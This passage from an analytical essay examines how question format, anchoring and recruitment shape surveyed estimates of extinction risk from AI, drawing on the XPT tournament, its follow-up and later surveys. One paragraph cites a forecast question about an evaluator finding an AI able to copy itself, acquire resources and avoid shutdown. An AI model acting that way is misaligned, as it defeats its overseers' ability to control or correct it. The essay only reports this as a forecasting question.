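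Even an experiment that tested both formats on both kinds of respondent would need careful interpretation. An AI researcher might first hear the question at a conference dinner where others say 10% and 20%. Being less worried, the researcher might say 5%, then repeat that figure in interviews, defend it in arguments and give it in two surveys. If a third survey asked for odds, the researcher might then write "1 in 20".

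An experiment would correctly find no format effect in this researcher, because the new form didn't change the answer. But the 5% came from the conversation at dinner. If the others had been talking about one chance in a thousand and one in ten thousand, the same mild disagreement might have led the researcher to say "one in a hundred thousand" and to keep repeating that instead. The estimate was distorted when the researcher first put a number on a vague belief, and that distortion is now part of what the researcher sincerely believes.

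A prepared answer is therefore good evidence that a person means the number, but weaker evidence that the number was free of outside influence when it was first formed. Researchers could look for such influence by asking experts when and how they first arrived at their estimates, although people may not remember. They could also compare experts who formed their views in different settings. For example, specialists in industrial safety, who often work with failure rates of one in a million, might start from much lower numbers than people who learned about AI risk from surveys reported in percentages.

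### The estimates that XPT participants read first

XPT participants could see other people's estimates in their background material. Besides the four estimates of 5%, the material on AI listed the philosopher Toby Ord's 1 in 10, a range of 0 to 10%, and 0.05%.

One critic suspected that all the 5% figures in this list had kept experts' answers close to 5%. But a participant who had put the risk of extinction from AI at 22% thought the list had held estimates down, because many people took Ord's 10%, and a similar figure from Joe Carlsmith, as the "doomer" position and didn't want to look more extreme.

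Both could be right about different people, but they would affect the headline numbers differently. If someone who believed 22% wrote 10% to seem reasonable, the mean would fall, but the median wouldn't change because both figures are above it. Someone who believed 0.1% but wrote 1% after reading a page of higher numbers would have crossed the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, and enough such people would have raised it. So the list is more likely to have raised the medians than lowered them, even if it discouraged some very high answers.

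Participants can also borrow a method instead of a number. Another participant recalled that roughly an eighth of their group had copied the steps in Carlsmith's forecast and filled in their own probabilities. Those people may have felt they had worked out the answer independently, but with six steps and moderate probabilities at each, they were likely to end up within a few percentage points of his estimate.

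A survey about AI progress shows how knowledgeable people use a number in the question. The research group Epoch AI analysed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, 73% of whom reported some professional or academic experience in AI. The survey told them that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined revenue running at $4.7 billion a year, a figure that relied on OpenAI numbers several months old. Many respondents seem to have multiplied it by two or three. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion.

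An up-to-date starting figure would have been about $6.4 billion, which triples to $19.2 billion. The old number therefore explains only a small part of the error, most of which came from expecting too little growth. Still, these respondents sensibly used the supplied figure as the start of a calculation. Respondents can't do this for human extinction because it has no past annual rate to project forward. An estimate shown beside an extinction question is more like a suggested answer, so respondents are less able to correct it with what they know.

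The organisers could measure the effect in a future tournament by giving all participants the same arguments but showing the earlier estimates to only a random half of them.

### Eight more weeks of argument

Karger and colleagues found that four months of argument in the XPT barely moved either side. If estimates of extinction risk came mostly from the way people happened to answer the form, more movement might be expected, because participants would have to justify their numbers and would discover that they couldn't.

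Some participants thought the discussion had been poor. They remembered teammates who barely took part, and one recalled a forecaster who estimated that fewer than 100 people would ever live in the future. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's second attempt, a smaller and more intensive project in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

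The sceptics and concerned participants read, forecast and talked online and by video for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The question, previously only about extinction, now also covered a collapse so severe that the world's population would stay below one million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

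| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking, by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year by which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

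The concerned group's estimate fell by a fifth, but argument was not the only cause. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

By the end, each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement when 50 to 100 hours had not.

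### What the remaining gap shows

Both groups answered the same question in percentages, yet their final medians, 20% and 0.12%, still differed by a factor of 167. A format that affects everyone alike can't create this gap. If the percentage format had multiplied every answer by 100, the underlying beliefs would be 0.2% and 0.0012%, which are still 167 times apart. If it had instead added a tenth of a percentage point to every answer, the beliefs would be 19.9% and 0.02%, which are about 1,000 times apart.

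The format could explain the gap only if it inflated the concerned group's answers 167 times as much as the sceptics'. That is hard to believe, particularly because the groups also disagreed on a question that wasn't answered in percentages: their estimates of when AI would replace humans as the main force in the world were 405 years apart. They also reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continent.

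So the difference between the groups looks mostly real. But the level of either estimate could still be wrong, because debate can only correct errors that somebody notices. A sceptic will attack a weak argument behind a concerned participant's 20%, but neither side has any reason to object if the percent scale has inflated both sides' numbers.

The sceptics did at least treat their low estimate as an actual probability. One of the questions that would most change people's minds was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find, by 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger says the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. Someone who had written 0.1% only to mean "practically never" would have struggled to say what would make it ten times larger. The same question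 was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Some of the disagreement may also come from people attaching different meanings to the same number. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The forensic clinicians who judged violent patients seemed to start with a level of concern and look for a number to match it. If forecasters do the same, a superforecaster who is used to distinguishing small probabilities may express serious concern as 1%, while someone whose colleagues talk about 20% or 50% needs a bigger number to express the same concern. This could explain part of the gap in percentages, but not the 405 years.

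### Agreement over 1,000 years

The two groups' estimates were much closer for the next 1,000 years, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. The Forecasting Research Institute takes this as evidence that they disagree largely about timing, and the compounding formula supports that reading. If the sceptics thought the yearly risk would stay constant, their 0.12% by 2100 would grow to only about 1.6% over 1,000 years. Their answer was about 19 times higher, so either they expected most of the danger to come later or the new question covered more than the old one. For the concerned group, a constant risk would take 20% by 2100 to about 94%. They said 40%, which makes sense if they think humanity will probably be safe once it has survived the arrival of very powerful AI.

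But the question now covered AI halving the human population or reducing average well-being below 4 out of 10, as well as extinction. The survey also listed these harms as separate outcomes, including at least three kinds of extinction. Unpacking and partition effects can both raise the total across such a list, and almost nobody has a firm view of the year 3000, so a long list of disasters could have pulled both groups towards similar totals.

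The distant dates that sceptics gave for AI's dominance suggest that much of the agreement is real, because that question contained no list of disasters. The institute could check this by asking another group for a single probability of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years, and a third group for the probability of extinction alone. If sceptics gave a single probability of 5% instead of 30%, the list would have produced most of the apparent agreement.

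### Who has been right so far?

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
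| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off. For example, they gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance, which was too low. This counts in the experts' favour and is a reason not to assume that superforecasters' low estimates are the careful ones.

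Over all 38 questions, however, the groups were about equally accurate. Experts also expected more change than superforecasters in clean energy, which made them less accurate there. The median expert predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024. Superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts may have been closer on AI partly because they expected faster change in general, which happened to occur in AI.

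Practice and knowledge gave both groups a large advantage over the educated public, whose typical score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of XPT participants. Yet the individual forecasters failed to beat a simple prediction that nothing would change. The institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that didn't happen, where that prediction is hard to beat.

None of this tests the format of the extinction question. For the Olympiad, forecasters predicted the year in which AI would win gold rather than choosing a tiny percentage. Accuracy on the resolved questions was also nearly uncorrelated with views on the long-term risks, so it can't show whether the AI experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% is nearer the truth.

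More questions will resolve in 2030. On one of them, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by a factor of nine. If he does not, it will favour the superforecasters' forecast by a factor of only 1.09, which is very weak evidence.

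## Does this change what the gap between public and expert estimates means?

When everyone answers in percentages, the public's median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 is 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. The *public–expert gap*, the difference between the public's and AI experts' estimates of the same event, is only a factor of 1.5.

The gap looks very different if we compare the same expert figures with the public's answer in odds, 1 in 30 million. The AI experts' estimate is then 900,000 times the public's, and the superforecasters' is 114,000 times as high.

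But this second comparison mixes formats, because only the public answered in odds and saw a list of rare events. The 900,000-fold difference may come partly from the groups' beliefs and partly from the question format, and we can't separate the two without asking experts for odds as well.

### If experts answered in odds

The table shows the comparison under three assumptions about how experts and superforecasters would respond to the odds form used for the public. Only the first row and the public's figures come from real answers.

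| Form and assumption | Superforecasters | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages, as recorded | 1 in 263 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 33 |
| Odds, if only the public shifts | 1 in 263 | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 33 |
| Odds, if everyone shifts 600,000-fold | 1 in 158 million | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 20 million |
| Odds, with titotal's suggested shifts | 1 in 263,000 | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 333,000 |

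If the answer format doesn't affect experts' and superforecasters' estimates, then whether the public seems more or less worried than they are depends on the format the public is given. The public's estimate would be five times the superforecasters' when people answer in percentages, but 114,000 times lower when they answer in odds. We couldn't say which group sees more danger without knowing which format better captures what the public thinks.

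If all three groups' estimates shift by the same factor, the experts' estimate stays 1.5 times the public's and about eight times the superforecasters'. But in a world of 8 billion people, the experts' estimate would fall from 240 million expected deaths to 400.

Such a shift would preserve the ratio between the two groups' estimates but change the difference in percentage points. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that ratios matter when someone multiplies a probability by the cost of a disaster, whereas percentage points matter to a government trying to keep a risk below, say, 5%. The choice of measure affects how we read the XPT even without a change of format. AI experts' estimates fell from 6% to 3%, and superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but the ratio fell only from 12 to 8.

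If superforecasters' estimates fell a thousandfold and experts' fell ten-thousandfold, as in titotal's hypothetical, the eightfold gap between the two groups would almost vanish. Both groups' estimates would still be around 100 times as high as the public's, so the main disagreement would be with the public, whose estimates had seemed to fall between theirs.

The figures of 900,000 and 114,000 are also the factors by which experts' and superforecasters' estimates would have to fall to match the public's odds answer. The public would stay between the other two groups only if superforecasters' estimates fell by a factor of more than 114,000 and experts' by less than 900,000. Such a large fall seems unlikely for superforecasters, who had already given one in a million for extinction by 2030 on the percentage form. But the public could evidently write small percentages too, since its median for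 2030 on the same form was 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. Its answers for 2100 still fell sharply when the form changed.

### Does the same belief produce the same answer?

A survey can compare two groups fairly only if people with the same belief give the same answer on average, whichever group they belong to. This property is called *measurement equivalence*. A mathematics exam full of long word problems would lack it if some pupils were still learning the language, because pupils equally good at mathematics could get different marks.

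Suppose the average beliefs of experts and the public are *b*ₑ and *b*ₚ, and the form adds artifacts *a*ₑ and *a*ₚ to their answers. If we measure everything in logarithms, so that differences stand for ratios, the gap we see is:

(*b*ₑ − *b*ₚ) + (*a*ₑ − *a*ₚ)

Measurement equivalence means that the second bracket is zero. A form can inflate everyone's answers and still meet this condition if it inflates both groups' answers by the same factor. If percentages raised experts' answers tenfold and the public's a thousandfold, the recorded ratio of 1.5 would correspond to a real ratio of 150.

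Researchers can test whether answer format affects the public and experts differently by randomly assigning members of each group to one of two formats and comparing how far each group's estimates shift. Dreksler and colleagues used this design for forecasts about AI and subjective experience. Their instructions explained that 50% means "equally likely as unlikely" and that 0% means certain not to happen. This should make it less likely that one group uses 50% for "I don't know" more often than the other. But the instructions wouldn't help anyone tell 1% from 0.001%, which matters far more for extinction. Even if both groups shifted equally, the two formats could share a distortion that affects one group more.

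Some evidence suggests that experts and superforecasters use the percent scale in the same way. Karger says that both groups gave extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, a chance of about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. If experts habitually wrote larger numbers than superforecasters for the same belief, the experts' estimate should have been higher here too. However, people can look up estimates of how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and a difference in habits might appear only when there is no such figure to start from.

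The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Some people may use bigger numbers for any risk. They may also believe that the world is fragile, which would raise all three of their estimates.

The public's percentages are probably more distorted than the experts'. One possible cause is what titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* calls humility bias. In its example, Ed knows almost nothing about supervolcanoes. He thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, so he puts the chance at 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high. If people reason like Ed, those who know least about a rare event will overestimate its probability the most.

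The Forecasting Research Institute's later check of participants' short-run accuracy fits this explanation. Members of the public who forecast more accurately tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk, but among experts accuracy and risk estimates were unrelated. The pattern among the public is only a correlation, and accurate forecasters may have had other reasons to be less worried.

### Different events, dates and people

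Many comparisons set a public estimate of one event against an expert estimate of another, which can distort the gap just as answer format can. According to Hadshar, the XPT counted AI as having caused extinction if it reduced the world's population below 5,000. ESPAI's direct question also includes "disempowerment", which could leave billions alive. The difference between ESPAI's 5% and the public's 2% is therefore weak evidence of whether AI researchers are more worried about extinction than the public.

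Broadening the definition of the outcome can change estimates by more than the public and experts differ. In the XPT, the experts' median for AI killing a tenth of humanity was four times their median for AI killing everyone, and the superforecasters' was nearly six times as high. The public and the experts differed on extinction by a factor of only 1.5.

The deadline matters too. These are the medians for extinction caused by AI, all given in percentages:

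| Deadline | Superforecasters | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 2% | 3% |

The experts' estimate is 20 times the public's for 2030 but almost the same for 2050, so a journalist could report a large gap or hardly any, depending on the date chosen. The general version of ESPAI's question has no deadline, although adding a 100-year limit left the median unchanged.

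Recruitment can also create a gap between two groups even if expertise has no effect on their estimates. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Suppose that people who attend such meetups put the risk at 10% and everyone else puts it at 1%, regardless of expertise. The experts would then average 4.8% and the superforecasters 1.8%, solely because of who was recruited.

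A reader of the institute's announcement suggested another kind of selection. Spending months on a forecasting tournament is natural for a superforecaster but odd for a scientist, so the experts who accepted may have been unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. The reader proposed testing this by giving participants a personality test and recruiting academics from unrelated fields as a comparison group. Those academics would give up as much time as the experts did, unlike people who answer a short online survey.

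Karger also described selection in the other direction. Three superforecasters turned him down because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks, and said they would rather do crosswords or read. That would have left a more worried group of superforecasters. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. Asking everyone for odds would not correct these selection effects.

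### Rankings, spending and changes over time

A change of format can badly distort probability estimates without changing how the risks rank. If a new format squared every probability, for example, the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI would become 0.0014% and their 0.074% for nuclear weapons would become 0.000055%. AI would still rank first, but extinction from AI would be rated 26 times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons instead of five times.

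Hadshar writes that superforecasters and Toby Ord disagree about the levels of AI, nuclear and natural risks but agree on the ratios between them. In her figures, they agree on the order but not on all the ratios. Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters' is five times theirs. When engineered pathogens are included, they disagree on the order too. Ord puts the risk from engineered pathogens at about 33 times the risk from nuclear war, while superforecasters put it at about a seventh. Ord was estimating existential catastrophe by 2120, which includes some outcomes that people survive, so part of the difference may come from his broader definition.

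The public's rankings depend on how researchers ask for them. The public's median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 2% for both AI and nuclear war. But when Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans in 2023 to choose the most likely cause of extinction from a list, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. The surveys reached different people, and the second didn't specify a time period. Still, rounding to whole percentages can hide a preference that people express when they have to choose.

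Decisions about money may be more stable than probabilities. Before and after the tournament, XPT participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000 among several risks, assign 100 new researchers, and divide $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. Hadshar reports that both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share every time, except that after the tournament superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk.

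So two groups whose estimates differed eightfold had nearly the same first priority. Hadshar suggests that participants thought AI was underfunded compared with other risks, which would explain why superforecasters favoured it for extra funding but not when dividing the $50 billion. But the answers don't show how serious anyone thinks the risk is, because a person who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a billion can still give it most of a fixed budget if the other options look even less worthwhile.

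A better budget question would include something outside the list of catastrophes, such as preventing malaria or road deaths. Researchers could randomly assign people to give the extinction risk as a percentage or as odds, then ask everyone to divide the same budget. If the two groups gave very different probabilities but divided the money alike, the format would have changed the number without changing the decision. Karger says he doesn't know whether people's views about what to do depend on how they are asked for probabilities. We can't assume they don't, because the forensic clinicians' decisions about keeping patients in hospital did depend on the format.

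Researchers can also compare a group's answers with its earlier answers to the same question. If the artifact *a* stays constant, it cancels out: (*b*₂ + *a*) − (*b*₁ + *a*) = *b*₂ − *b*₁. LEAP allows this comparison because experts, superforecasters and the public receive identical questions. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040. Panellists divided their probability among the levels of a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

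| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81 levels. A constant artifact can't explain that growth, but its size could still be misleading, because people who partly divide the probability equally among the levels seem to change their minds less than they really have. For the public's real change to have matched the experts' change of +0.20, the public would have to give an equal split a weight of about 65% while experts gave it none. So the experts' views probably moved more than the public's.

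In other LEAP answers, the public expected slower AI progress than experts did but was gloomier about the results, so it is too simple to call one group more worried. The median member of the public expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks in 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. Only 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Neither question involved tiny probabilities, so trouble with the percent scale doesn't explain these differences.

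### Should governments use these numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should disregard estimates of extinction risk from AI. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by studying small ones. Extinction from AI has no comparable record and no reliable model, so an estimate is a personal judgment. They think a government needs better grounds than personal judgment for restricting what people may do.

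In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the middle half of AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of superforecasters gave 1% or less. Asking the questions differently might have produced other numbers.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that good forecasters' track records don't solve the problem. They consider two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never writes less than 1%. They calculate that if the two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, each would need to make around 100 million forecasts for us to be 95% sure of the unrestricted forecaster scoring better under logarithmic scoring, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

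Those totals are so large partly because the forecasters answer different questions, so luck has a large effect on the comparison. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under logarithmic scoring, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. That is still far more than the XPT included, but a large experiment on rare events could include that many.

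titotal also thinks that extinction estimates are too uncertain to be informative and are more likely to confuse people than to help them. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, disagrees. She works at the forecasting website Metaculus and previously worked at the Forecasting Research Institute. Policymakers will rely on beliefs about the future anyway, she argues, and a number is clearer than a phrase such as "very unlikely", which people interpret in very different ways. Numbers also make it easier to see how opinions change. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, two weeks before the invasion.

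That is a good argument for forecasting, but those probabilities were all in the middle of the scale, where a change of format can't alter them by a factor of thousands. Hickman's example about AI shows how hard small numbers are to handle. She imagines a sceptic who puts extinction risk at one in a million and would raise it to one in a thousand after a huge AI-assisted cyberattack. She calls this a tenfold increase, but it is a thousandfold one. The sceptic also gives the attack a 1% chance, so the original risk must be at least 1% of one in a thousand, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's starting figure.

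Karger thinks people should keep the estimates but treat them as more uncertain. The published confidence intervals don't include this added uncertainty. A reader of the institute's announcement noticed that, for extinction from all causes, the upper limit was only two to five times the lower one, depending on the group. These intervals show how much the median might change if the institute gave the same form to more people of the same kind, but not how much it might change with a different form.

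Karger recommends checking whether a decision changes when someone uses the experts' figure instead of the superforecasters'. We can extend that check to other formats. Suppose a programme would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a hundredth, and a government is willing to pay $10 million to save a life. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, the programme is worth the following:

| Risk before the programme | Expected lives saved | Value |
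|---|---|---|
| 3% (AI experts) | 2.4 million | $24 trillion |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 304,000 | $3 trillion |
| 1 in 333,000 (AI experts, with titotal's shift) | 240 | $2.4 billion |
| 1 in 30 million (public, in odds) | 2.7 | $27 million |

A programme costing $20 million is worthwhile on every row, and one costing $1 billion is worthwhile on all but the last. One costing $100 billion is worthwhile only if the percentages are roughly right. So a government needs to know which format is best only when a policy is expensive.

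Allowing for more uncertainty won't necessarily make the risk look smaller. A government that thinks 3% and 1 in 333,000 are equally likely to be right should use their average, about 1.5%, in this calculation. The lower figure is 10,000 times smaller, but giving it equal weight only halves the expected benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of reasoning because a barely supported probability can justify drastic action if the possible loss is large enough.

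Narayanan and Kapoor would rather governments chose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restricting AI development because they think restrictions would increase the danger. A reader of their essay replied that, if the risk is so uncertain, policies should also make sense if it turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, since those people cite high estimates. On that view, advocates of restrictions need to show that the 3% isn't a product of the percent scale. By the reader's reasoning, anyone who treats the risk as negligible because the public's answer in odds was 1 in 30 million would likewise need to show that the odds format didn't produce that answer.
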